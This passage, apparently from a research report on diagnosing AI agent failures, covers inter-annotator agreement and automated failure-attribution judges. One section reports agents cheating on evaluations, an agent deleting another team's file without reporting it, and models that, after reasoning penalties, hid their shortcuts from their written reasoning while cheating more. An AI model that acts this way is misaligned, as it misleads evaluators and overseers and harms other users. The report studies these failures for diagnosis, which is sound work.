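| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version, no tools needed | 2.76% | 41.96% | 8.29% | 46.98% | +33.67 |
| GPT-4o, tools needed for part of the task | 0.82% | 4.89% | 4.89% | 89.40% | 0.00 |

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before acting, its gap on tasks that need tools fell from +42.58 to +1.96. The standard version usually identified the need for a tool but often failed to use the right one, and reasoning first seems to have fixed most of this. If the two versions also differ in training, reasoning may not explain the whole fall.

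On tasks that need no tools, however, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often judged correctly that it could manage alone, but called tools anyway. Whether that is a bad choice depends on the consequences. An agent that looks up a fact it already knows wastes a little time, and a cautious agent might reasonably do so before an important payment.

The last row shows why an investigator needs all four cells. GPT-4o's gap is exactly zero because the two mismatches were equally common, but it was wrong on both counts in 89% of tasks.

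### Estimating beliefs from inside the model

All these studies rely on what a model writes or answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead estimated an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. The researchers trained classifiers to predict its position from its internal activity, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position.

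They then divided the expected loss from each move in the same way as the invoice table above:

Δ = R + I

Here Δ is the loss compared with an agent that knows its true position. R, the belief-action gap, is the loss compared with the best move given the agent's own estimated belief. I is the value of the information it lacked. Over 3,194 decisions, the averages were:

| | Δ | R | I |
|---|---|---|---|
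| Before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

The total loss fell by only 15%, but the belief-action gap fell by 43%. After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its estimated beliefs much more closely, although those beliefs had become less precise.

However, the estimates behind R are weak. The inferred values predicted 29% of moves from unfamiliar positions before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among four directions would give 25%. Part of the fall in R may therefore reflect a better estimate of the agent's values. Inferring values from the agent's own moves also makes a consistently bad habit look like a preference. Okcu and colleagues say their measures separate the availability of information from its use "without by themselves identifying the cause of each failure".

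Their clearest evidence is three cases in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked, it correctly reported that the wall blocked that direction.

### Mistakes and choices that serve another aim

Whether a choice is good or bad depends on the aim. The reference in *STOCKTAKE* minimises cost because the prompt tells the agent to do so. But suppose the invoice agent's training rewarded it for every invoice it closed. Paying despite the warning would then raise the agent's score, even though it was a bad choice for the company. The codebook labels this a decision error, just as it would if the agent had misjudged the risk, but the fixes differ. Practice in weighing risks might help an agent that misjudged the warning. If the agent had learned to close invoices regardless of the risk, the developer would have to change the reward or make the payment tool block the payment.

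Cheating on tests is the best-studied case of a choice that serves another aim. It often turns a failure into an apparent pass, so an investigator who examines only failed runs will miss much of it. In one form, which NIST calls solution contamination, an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in a realistic setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's tests of hacking skills used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

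Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with the 14.1% for GPT-5.4, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

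According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition covers three kinds of behaviour, whatever the agent's motive: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent may have wanted to reach its target by the quickest route, but it may also have overlooked the sign that the file was in use, or not known that it had to ask.

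To separate these explanations, an investigator could first check whether the agent's input showed that the file was in use, and then re-run the task with the rule about other teams' files stated explicitly. If the agent still deletes the file, the investigator could lower the target so that the agent can meet it by deleting only unused files. If the agent then spares the file, it was probably putting its own result ahead of the other team's interests. If it still deletes the file, it may just be careless.

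### When written reasoning leaves out the motive

An agent sometimes states its motive in its reasoning, as when it writes that it will edit a test because it can't fix the code. But training can remove such admissions without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

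Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. The direction of the change agrees with Baker and colleagues' earlier finding on penalised reasoning.

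An agent's silence about a motive is therefore weak evidence that it had none. In the final stage of Google's run, an investigator who relied on admissions would have misclassified more than a third of the shortcuts, perhaps as honest errors. An admission is better evidence, especially if the agent's later actions fit it. Silence is even less informative if the developer penalised the content of the agent's reasoning during training.

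Even reasoning that nobody has trained in this way may not show how the agent reached its choice. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted their maze agent and made it choose a move at once. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, the choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later text may have justified a choice the agent had already made.

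The text still influenced the choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the agent's second-favourite move was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move only 9.6% of the time. An investigator can test a stated motive in the same way. If the invoice agent wrote "the boxes will probably arrive" before it paid, the investigator can delete that sentence and resume the run several times to see whether the agent still pays. If it pays just as often, the sentence probably did not cause the payment.

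The investigator may still not know what the agent was aiming at, but the trace can show that the agent saw the warning, restated the policy and could have held the payment. That is enough to label the failure a "decision error", with the aim marked "unresolved".

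## Labelling failures by hand and measuring agreement

One investigator may label the ignored warning a decision error, while another reads the same trace, concludes that the agent never noticed the warning, and labels it a perception error. If careful people often disagree this way, a developer can't learn much from a count of decision errors across hundreds of runs. Researchers therefore have several people label the same runs and measure how often they agree.

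### From the pilot to the final label

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Two or more annotators label a small pilot sample with a draft of the codebook.
2. They compare their labels, rewrite the rules for the categories they confused and try again on fresh runs. Then they freeze the codebook.
3. Each annotator labels the main sample alone and notes the evidence for each label.
4. Someone computes the agreement from these independent labels, before any discussion.
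5. The annotators settle their disagreements together, or another person adjudicates. Everyone's original labels stay on file.

Li and colleagues, who classify failures by source, type, stage and capability, followed most of this sequence. After a pilot in which kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, they rewrote the codebook and the rules for borderline cases, then froze both. A second annotator, who had practised on separate records, then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels or any model's suggestions. Kappa rose to between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the label and the collection. The clearer rules probably account for much of the rise.

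Agreement has to be computed before annotators discuss their labels, because discussion resolves the disagreements being measured. The annotators of the TraceElephant benchmark discussed uncertain cases until they were unanimous, so agreement on the final labels would have been perfect however hard the runs were to judge. Chen and colleagues therefore report agreement from the first round of labelling.

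Adjudication can change many annotations. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three people label 536 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Each annotator chose all the categories that applied, a primary category, and the earliest point in the run where someone could have acted on the error. A fourth person then reviewed the traces and could overrule any of them. The final annotation matched all three originals in every detail in 187 runs, but matched none of them in 100 runs. Almost a fifth of the final annotations therefore rest, at least in part, on one person's judgement. They also released the original labels, so others can check those decisions.

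### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators label 100 failed runs of the invoice agent. The rows below show the first annotator's labels and the columns show the second's.

| | Decision | Knowledge | Perception | Manipulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 48 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Perception | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Manipulated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
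| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on the 70 runs along the diagonal. But they would sometimes have agreed even if each had handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Both would have picked "decision error" with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, for example. Adding up the four labels gives the agreement expected by chance:

pₑ = 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.425

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with this figure:

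κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.425) ÷ (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.48

The annotators thus achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 100 runs, and its 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.63.

A single kappa doesn't show which rule needs work. In this table, 14 of the 30 disagreements are between decision and knowledge errors, so the annotators should start with the rule that separates those two. They can also compute kappa for one label at a time. Both annotators used "knowledge error" for ten runs and neither used it for 70, so they agree 80% of the time on whether the label applies. Chance alone would give 68%, so kappa for this label is only about 0.38.

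Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators. It uses the share of annotator pairs who agree on each run, which is 1, ⅓ or 0 for three annotators. If all three agree on 60 runs, only two agree on 30 and none agree on the other 10, the average agreement is (60 + 30 × ⅓) ÷ 100 = 0.70. Chance agreement is calculated from the annotators' pooled labels. If each label's share is the same as before, kappa is again 0.48.

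Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha for the invoice runs is also about 0.48. It still works when some annotators have skipped some runs, and it can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. For instance, if one annotator blames step 14, blaming step 15 could count as a smaller disagreement than blaming step 40.

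All three measures fall when one label dominates, because chance agreement rises. If the annotators had used the four labels equally often, the same 70 matches would have given a kappa of 0.60. *Getting the whole story*, a study of patients' complaints and staff reports about unsafe care, used Gwet's AC1 to correct for uneven labels. With q labels, where label k has share πₖ, AC1 replaces the chance term with

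pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) ÷ (q − 1)

This gives a chance agreement of 0.19 for the invoice runs and an AC1 of about 0.63, compared with a kappa of 0.48 for the same labels. Readers comparing studies therefore have to check which measure each one used.

Researchers also describe these numbers inconsistently. Qi and colleagues call a kappa of 0.67 "substantial" agreement, while *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, a study of the errors behind surgical deaths, calls 0.79 "moderate".

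### Published agreement figures

The timing matters when comparing agreement figures for agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest, for agents that carry out scientific research from first idea to written report. The figures below are kappas unless marked otherwise.

| Study | What people labelled | Agreement | When the researchers measured it |
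|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 14 failure modes in 15 runs | 0.88 | While developing the codebook |
| Li and colleagues, pilot | Draft labels | 0.3–0.4 | Before revising the codebook |
| Li and colleagues, later check | Source, type, stage and capability of 230 failures | 0.61–0.79 | After freezing the codebook, from blind labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible component | 0.72 (alpha) | First round, before discussion |
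| Chen and colleagues | Step that caused the failure | 0.64 (alpha) | First round, before discussion |
| Fei and colleagues | 45 failure patterns in 50 runs | 0.85 | Last of five rounds, with revisions in between |
| Luan and colleagues | Repeated or stalled progress in 536 runs, the weakest of four categories | 0.374 | Before adjudication |

The two highest figures come from people who were still refining the categories while labelling. Fei and colleagues' three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs, then added, merged or clarified categories, and apparently returned to the same runs in the next round. By the fifth round they knew both the runs and the reasoning behind every definition. Their kappa of 0.85 shows that they could apply their own categories consistently, but a newcomer with only the written codebook might do worse. Li and colleagues' second annotator comes closer to testing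 how a newcomer would do.

Chen and colleagues' figures have a different weakness. It is unclear how many first-round runs received the two or more labels that alpha requires, because the researchers write that they divided those runs evenly among three annotators.

Agreement also varies within a codebook. Fei and colleagues found it easier to agree on failures that leave clear evidence in the agent's files. In one run, the agent's report gave a slimmed-down model's energy use as about 596 picojoules, while its results file listed 1,191.4. Anyone can confirm that mismatch, but it is harder to show that an agent reviewed its work without enough scepticism. Fei and colleagues treat their counts of such failures as less certain, though they don't publish separate agreement figures for the two kinds.

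Annotators in Luan and colleagues' study had difficulty deciding when a retry becomes a repetition. Pairs agreed 79% of the time on whether a run contained repeated or stalled progress, but kappa was only 0.374. The study's rule excludes a single justified retry and any retry with new information. It counts repetition only after the trace has shown that the current plan can't succeed. Even with this rule, the adjudicator added the category in 86 runs where none of the three annotators had marked it.

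### Do people agree more on where than on why?

The most direct evidence comes from TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 486 failed runs. Of these, 400 are customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, averaging about 29 steps, and 86 are coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging about 120. Three people labelled each run. They identified the decisive step and the phase in which the mistake arose (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification). They also chose a reference category, based on whether the mistake contradicted the task instructions, something earlier in the run, or something within the same step.

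| Label | τ²-Bench, Fleiss' kappa | τ²-Bench, pairs who agreed | SWE-Bench Pro, Fleiss' kappa | SWE-Bench Pro, pairs who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | 0.91 | 91.2% | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Phase | 0.73 | 84.0% | 0.42 | 61.8% |
| Reference category | 0.41 | 68.9% | 0.38 | 52.4% |

On both sets, people agreed most on where the run failed and least on what the mistake contradicted. On τ²-Bench, pairs chose different steps in 8.8% of comparisons and different categories in 31.1%. Choosing different steps could explain some of the disagreement about the category, but in at least 22% of comparisons two people chose the same step and categorised it differently.

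The categories may cause some of the disagreement. When the invoice agent pays, it contradicts both the company policy in its instructions and the warning it received earlier in the run, so an annotator could defend either category.

The agreement on steps is probably too high, because the annotators saw steps proposed by three language models before choosing, and people who see the same suggestions may converge on them. The final labels matched individual models' proposals in 53% to 77% of τ²-Bench runs and 31% to 56% of coding runs, so the annotators didn't simply copy any one model. But we can't tell from these match rates how often they would have agreed without the suggestions.

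The other reason affects only the coding runs. Qi and colleagues labelled 110 of these, then removed the 24 in which no two people had chosen the same step. If those runs count as complete disagreement, the share of agreeing pairs falls from 66.7% to about 52%. Chance agreement on one step out of 120 is close to zero, so kappa would also be roughly 0.52. That is still above the 0.42 for the phase, but by much less.

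Luan and colleagues' raw agreement figures point the other way, but they aren't directly comparable, because annotators had only four categories to choose from and many more points in the run. All three annotators chose the same primary category in 85.6% of runs and the same point in 73.9%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 for the primary category. It isn't defined for the exact point, because each run has its own set of points, but it was 0.81 for the type of event at that point, such as an agent's action or a tool's result.

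The primary-category figures are also inconsistent. Pairs agreed 89.9% of the time, so a kappa of 0.62 implies chance agreement of about 73%. Chance agreement that high requires at least 84% of the annotators' labels to be in a single category. The largest category has 38% of the final labels, and the adjudicator's reported changes are too few to explain the difference. Luan and colleagues describe their categories as visible symptoms, so even a reliable figure would be weak evidence of agreement on causes.

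Li and colleagues' check is a better counterexample. For failures from research papers, kappa was 0.79 for the source and 0.72 for the specific type, but 0.61 for the stage of the process. A paper that reports a failure often explains it too, which may have made the cause easier to identify than the stage. For the GitHub records, kappa for the four labels was between 0.65 and 0.71.

Reviewers of surgical deaths also agreed well on causes. In the second pilot of the tool for classifying the errors involved, which covered 430 cases, kappa was 0.85 for decision-making and 0.79 for situational awareness, which roughly corresponds to perception and understanding. Kappa across all four of the tool's domains was 0.69. The researchers had refined the tool after the first pilot, and agreement rose on five of six measures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on situational awareness, so agreement on every category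 needs to be checked again after a codebook is revised.

People seem to agree more on where a long agent run went wrong than on why, but they can agree well on causes when the record explains what happened or the categories are few and distinct. None of these studies measured agreement on the four causes in the invoice example, so a company that adopts those causes as labels would need to test them in its own pilot.

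### When annotators see a summary

Agreement also depends on how much of the record the annotators see. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked in ChatGPT conversations for failures that the user gave no sign of noticing. The two annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the result matters for human annotators too.

At first, each model labelled the transcripts directly. Potts and Sudhof then added a preliminary stage in which both models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tagged individual turns with up to 63 signals, such as a frustrated user or an assistant admitting a mistake. Before labelling, each annotator received a short report of these tags, with or without the transcript. The table gives Cohen's kappa for a sample of 10,000 conversations.

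| What the annotator saw | Whether there was a failure, and whether it was visible | Type of invisible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Report of signals and transcript | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Report of signals only | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Agreement was highest when the annotators could not see the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method for their main analysis because they wanted to find broad patterns rather than judge individual conversations. But both annotators worked from the same report, which they had helped to write. If the tags missed a failure, both annotators would probably miss it too, and so they would still agree.

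Human annotators could raise their kappa in the same way, by all working from a one-page summary of each run. If the summary left out the payment system's warning, they might all conclude that the agent had paid in good faith. A researcher who shortens the evidence should therefore compare some of the labels with labels based on the full trace.

### What accident investigators found

Researchers have tested HFACS, the aviation scheme behind the distinction between perceptual and decision errors, for longer than any scheme for agents, with conflicting results. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, classify 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 HFACS categories. The participants classified the same factors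 again two weeks later. Ergai and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and concluded that the scheme was reliable. Participants agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than with one another's.

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in a small military air traffic control organisation. Consensus was low among both the air traffic controllers and the human factors specialists who did the coding. *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010) tested trained raters on a more detailed version of HFACS from the US Department of Defense. On average, the raters agreed at the required level that a code was causal for only 22.5% of the codes they had selected.

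The tasks help explain the difference. Ergai and colleagues gave their participants causal factors already extracted from the accident reports, so each person only had to choose a category. The raters in the 2010 study also had to judge what had been causal, and they chose from a longer list of codes. More detailed categories alone can lower agreement. In *Getting the whole story*, AC1 for patients' reports was 0.69 for broad domains but 0.55 for narrower problem categories.

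Annotators of agent runs usually face the harder task, since they have to find the mistake before they can classify it. A researcher can measure the two parts separately by first letting annotators choose the step themselves, then giving them all the same step to label. If agreement is low only in the first round, the problem is in finding the mistake, and the codebook may be sound. The 2010 study recommends that organisations test a scheme with its intended users before adopting it widely.

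### Why agreement doesn't make a label true

Disagreement limits how accurate the labels can be. In the invoice example, the two annotators gave different labels to 30 runs. If each run has one correct label, at most one of them is right about each of those 30, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both annotators could be wrong about every run they agree on.

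Annotators are likely to make the same mistakes when they are all missing the same evidence or following the same misleading rule. For example, all the Who&When annotators had to name a responsible agent, even for runs that a content filter had cut short.

Luan and colleagues' adjudicator changed the annotations for 23 (11%) of the 210 runs that all three annotators had annotated identically. The adjudicator may have been wrong in some of these cases, but a researcher who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed them all.

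Intervention tests are therefore worth running on a sample of unanimous labels. Three annotators may all call the ignored warning a decision error because they read the same sentence about company policy in the agent's reasoning. If the agent pays just as often after an investigator deletes the warning from its input, it may never have considered the warning, and the label is open to doubt.

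## Labelling failures with a model and checking its verdicts

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow. For the *AgentRx* benchmark, annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, or almost 43 hours for 115 runs. At that rate, 1,000 failed invoice runs would take about 370 hours. A model judge can read the runs much faster, but it has to correctly identify both the faulty step and the cause, and a judge that is good at one can be poor at the other.

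### One prompt over the whole trace

In the simplest design, the judge receives the task, the whole trace, a definition of the faulty step and a list of categories, and answers once. A second design shows it the trace one step at a time until it reports an error, and a third repeatedly asks it which half of the trace contains the mistake. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on the 184 failures in Who&When. With a single prompt, GLM-5.2 as judge identified the right agent in 62.5% of runs but the exact step in only 17.9%. When searching by halves, it identified the exact step more often (31.5%) but the agent less often (54.9%).

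The single prompt picked a step within three of the correct one in 68.5% of runs, though 126 of these runs have at most ten steps, which makes a near miss easy. That accuracy may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but not for labelling causes automatically, since neighbouring steps can contain different mistakes. In tests by Qi and colleagues, existing methods found the exact step in 35% to 50% of the shortest runs but in fewer than 15% of the longest.

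### Turning rules into checks

*AgentRx* describes a program that gives the judge a list of broken rules along with the trace:

1. It converts the trace to a common format.
2. From the tool descriptions and any written policy, a model writes constraints that every run should satisfy.
3. The model adds constraints specific to this run, based on the task and on what earlier steps returned.
4. The program tests each constraint wherever it applies, using code or a second model call, and logs every violation with its evidence.
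5. The judge reads the trace, the violation log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each category. It then names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure.

In the customer-service run with the miscounted T-shirts, for example, one constraint recounted the options from the tool's response. A constraint for the invoice agent might require every payment to equal the invoice total minus any credit notes. It would catch a forgotten credit note, but it would miss the misread 8 if the program had only the total the agent had written down.

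The benchmark contains 29 retail customer-service runs, 42 runs of an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, and 44 web and file tasks by Magentic-One. Five of its nine failure categories describe the agent's own mistakes: departing from the plan or instructions, inventing information, making an invalid tool call, misreading a tool's output, and misunderstanding the user's goal. The other four are an underspecified request, a request that no tool supports, a block by a safety or access restriction, and a system failure. Most of these four would be outside faults in the sample codebook.

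The table compares a single prompt with the best version of the program for each kind of run, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Runs | Step, single prompt | Step, AgentRx | Category, single prompt | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (29) | 32.2% | 54.0% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Cloud faults (42) | 80.9% | 83.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Web and files (44) | 31.8% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 37.1% |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 23.6 percentage points in step accuracy and 22.9 in cause accuracy, but the largest gains in its main results are 21.8 and 14.9. Even these are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best version for each kind of run using the same runs they report. The program helped most in retail, where the agent had a written policy to check against. On the long web and file traces, adding the violation log lowered step accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%, and the best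 version used only the checklist. The high step scores for cloud faults are partly due to the short runs, which have a median of three steps.

### Following each error until it is repaired or does damage

A violation log can point to many mistakes that had no effect on the result, since agents repair most of their errors. TrajDebug, the program by Qi and colleagues, tries to remove these before it chooses a step:

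1. A model writes a full, a medium and a brief version of every step, so that later stages can read nearby steps in detail and distant ones in summary.
2. The program records an error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and what it contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result.
3. It merges errors that contradict the same thing, so that a mistake repeated in five steps counts once.
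4. It checks whether a later step corrected each error and whether the error did damage. Damage means an irreversible change, wrong content that persists in later steps or the final state, or a correction that used up more than half the run.
5. A model chooses the faulty step from the errors that did damage.

In the invoice run, the misread total would remain on the list because the agent paid that amount. If the agent had reread the scan two steps later and corrected itself, the program would discard the error.

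Averaged over seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug identified the exact step 34.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best single prompt, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. TrajDebug ran on Qwen3-235B, which reached only 25.7% with a single prompt, so the procedure added 8.4 percentage points on the same model. AgentRx, also run on Qwen3-235B, reached 23.1%, below the single prompt, so its gains on its own retail runs did not carry over.

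TrajDebug's lead was largest on coding runs that averaged 120 steps, where it scored 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for the best single prompts. On two of the seven sets, replacing its condensed versions of each step with a truncated trace cut average accuracy from 38.6% to 17.6%, below the plain prompt's 30.1%. The later stages can therefore make results worse than a plain prompt's when they don't receive the relevant evidence. TrajDebug also gives each error a type, but Qi and colleagues scored only its choice of step.

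### Tracing what each step used

An agent's mistake often becomes visible only after other steps have built on it. DeFA, the program by Deng and colleagues, reconstructs these connections:

1. It links steps that belong together by format, such as a tool request and its result, and steps where one used information from another.
2. It divides a long trace into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the others.
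3. It lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
4. It traces each suspect back to its source and forward to its effects, including any later correction.
5. The judge considers whether correcting each plausible step would have saved the run, then names a step, an agent and a category.

In one run, a browsing agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, and another agent compared two top-ten lists at step 16. The answer at step 19 was that the lists shared five films, but they shared six. By following the link from step 12 to step 16, the judge could detect that the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the retrieved table. Under the sample codebook, this would be a perception error because the entry was in the agent's input.

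On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step in 49% to 53% of runs, depending on the model, while the best competing method for each model found it in 39% to 44%. When the judge saw the same steps without the links between them, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Among runs of 33 to 130 steps, even the full version of DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2%.

Deng and colleagues scored categories on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose creators inserted an error into each run.

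| Method | Step | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, three models | 68–72% | 26–28% |
| DeFA, three models | 76–80% | 34–41% |

With GLM-5.2, DeFA correctly identified the step where the mistake occurred in 80.3% of runs and the category of the mistake in 41.0%. So in at least 39% of runs, it found the mistake but put it in the wrong category, which could have led a developer who relied on the label to choose the wrong fix.

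### Searching longer for evidence

In a very long trace, a judge may settle on a plausible explanation before it has read the relevant part. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* tests a remedy called Continual Search. The judge can open parts of the trace as needed. After its first answer, it receives three more prompts with instructions to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not yet read. In a control condition, the extra prompts contain only an instruction to reconsider.

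The researchers built a set of 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. They scored the category labels with F1, which penalises both missed and false labels and equals 1 when there are neither. Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search but only to 0.479 in the control condition. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 in both conditions, so for that model, searching for new evidence added nothing over reconsidering. On a separate set of 33 research runs, Continual Search helped each model locate the error correctly in only two more runs.

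Extra prompts can lower accuracy when there is little left to read. On short Who&When runs, they reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%, probably by pushing it to abandon correct answers. On the long traces in the *TRAIL* benchmark, a majority vote over four separate answers from Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, compared with 0.482 for one answer and 0.543 for Continual Search. The vote also cost almost twice as much as Continual Search.

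*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts the search from a user's complaint. For the invoice agent, this might be the merchant's message that only £1,170 had arrived. The program collects earlier steps related to the complaint, classifies each by its role, such as introducing the error, passing it on or merely showing it, and ranks them by how strongly they connect to the complaint. A model then proposes up to four hypothetical repairs and rates whether each would resolve the complaint with few changes. When there is no complaint, the program uses information about the failed task instead. Its accuracy on the two parts of Who&When was 37% and 14% higher, in relative terms, than the best rival's. Nobody re-runs the agent with the repairs, so the ratings are a language model's predictions and can't replace an intervention test.

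Judges' scores on the long traces in *TRAIL* have nearly doubled since the benchmark came out in 2025, but judges still get the location or category of most labelled errors wrong. The best model at release was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 11%. Joint accuracy requires both the location and the category of an error to be right. In 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 14.3% with one answer and 20.7% with Continual Search.

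### Methods that need few or no step labels

Another approach looks for unusual steps in the trace without asking a model for a verdict. An open model reads the trace, and a program examines the model's internal numerical representation of each step.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on about 100 successful runs to learn how these numbers normally change. In a failed run, the network flags the steps that deviate most from that pattern. On 88 failures from the same benchmark as the training runs, it achieved an F1 of 0.435, compared with 0.411 for a standard outlier-detection method and 0.181 for GPT-5. Picking one step at random scored 0.255, so GPT-5 with that prompt was a weak baseline. On Who&When, the network scored 0.225 and GPT-5 scored 0.152.

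Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learn from failed runs instead. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so the common patterns in the numbers mainly describe ordinary behaviour. Their program, SOAP, gives a high score to steps that fit a chosen band of these patterns poorly. Later steps can look more unusual than the mistake they inherited, so SOAP passes some of their score back:

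adjusted score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

S(i) is the step's own score, and B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step i when it processes them. If γ is 0.6, a final step with a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9 because no steps follow it. An earlier misreading scores only 0.5, but the steps that depend on it average 0.8, which raises its score to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.98. SOAP therefore attributes the failure to the misreading.

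With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% and 34.5% of runs from the two parts of Who&When. The best prompted method on the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP still needs some labels to choose its settings, and the researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs for this.

Neither method assigns failures to categories. An unusual step could be a misreading, a bad choice or a rare but correct action, so an investigator can use these scores to choose which steps to inspect but can't determine from them what needs repair.

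### How a judge can score well without checking the run

Suppose the invoice agent writes that the total is £1,370. To know that this is wrong, a judge has to compare the statement with the invoice. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined whether benchmarks actually require such comparisons. They propose four tests:

- **Input restriction:** can a simple program predict the labelled step or agent from only part of the trace, such as the text of one step at a time?
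- **Cue following:** if the feature that gives the answer away moves but the error stays where it is, does the judge's answer change?
- **Residual accuracy:** how often is the judge right on the runs that the simple program gets wrong?
- **Aggregation:** does the ranking of two methods hold when the mix of failures or the scoring rule changes?

For the input restriction test, Xu and Gao trained a classifier that weighs the words in each step without seeing the task or any other step. Using only the agent's reasoning, it found the inserted error in all 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by smolagents, another agent system. GPT-4.1 read the complete ALFAgent runs and found 58.8% of the errors. The classifier gave its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". It may have detected traces left when the benchmark's creators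 inserted the errors, or the mistakes may have been unusually plain in the text of the faulty steps. In either case, a high score on these runs doesn't show that a judge compared steps.

The ALFAgent runs also contained a simpler cue to the error's location. The procedure that inserted the error left no reasoning text in later steps, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 runs. To see which judges used this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0.

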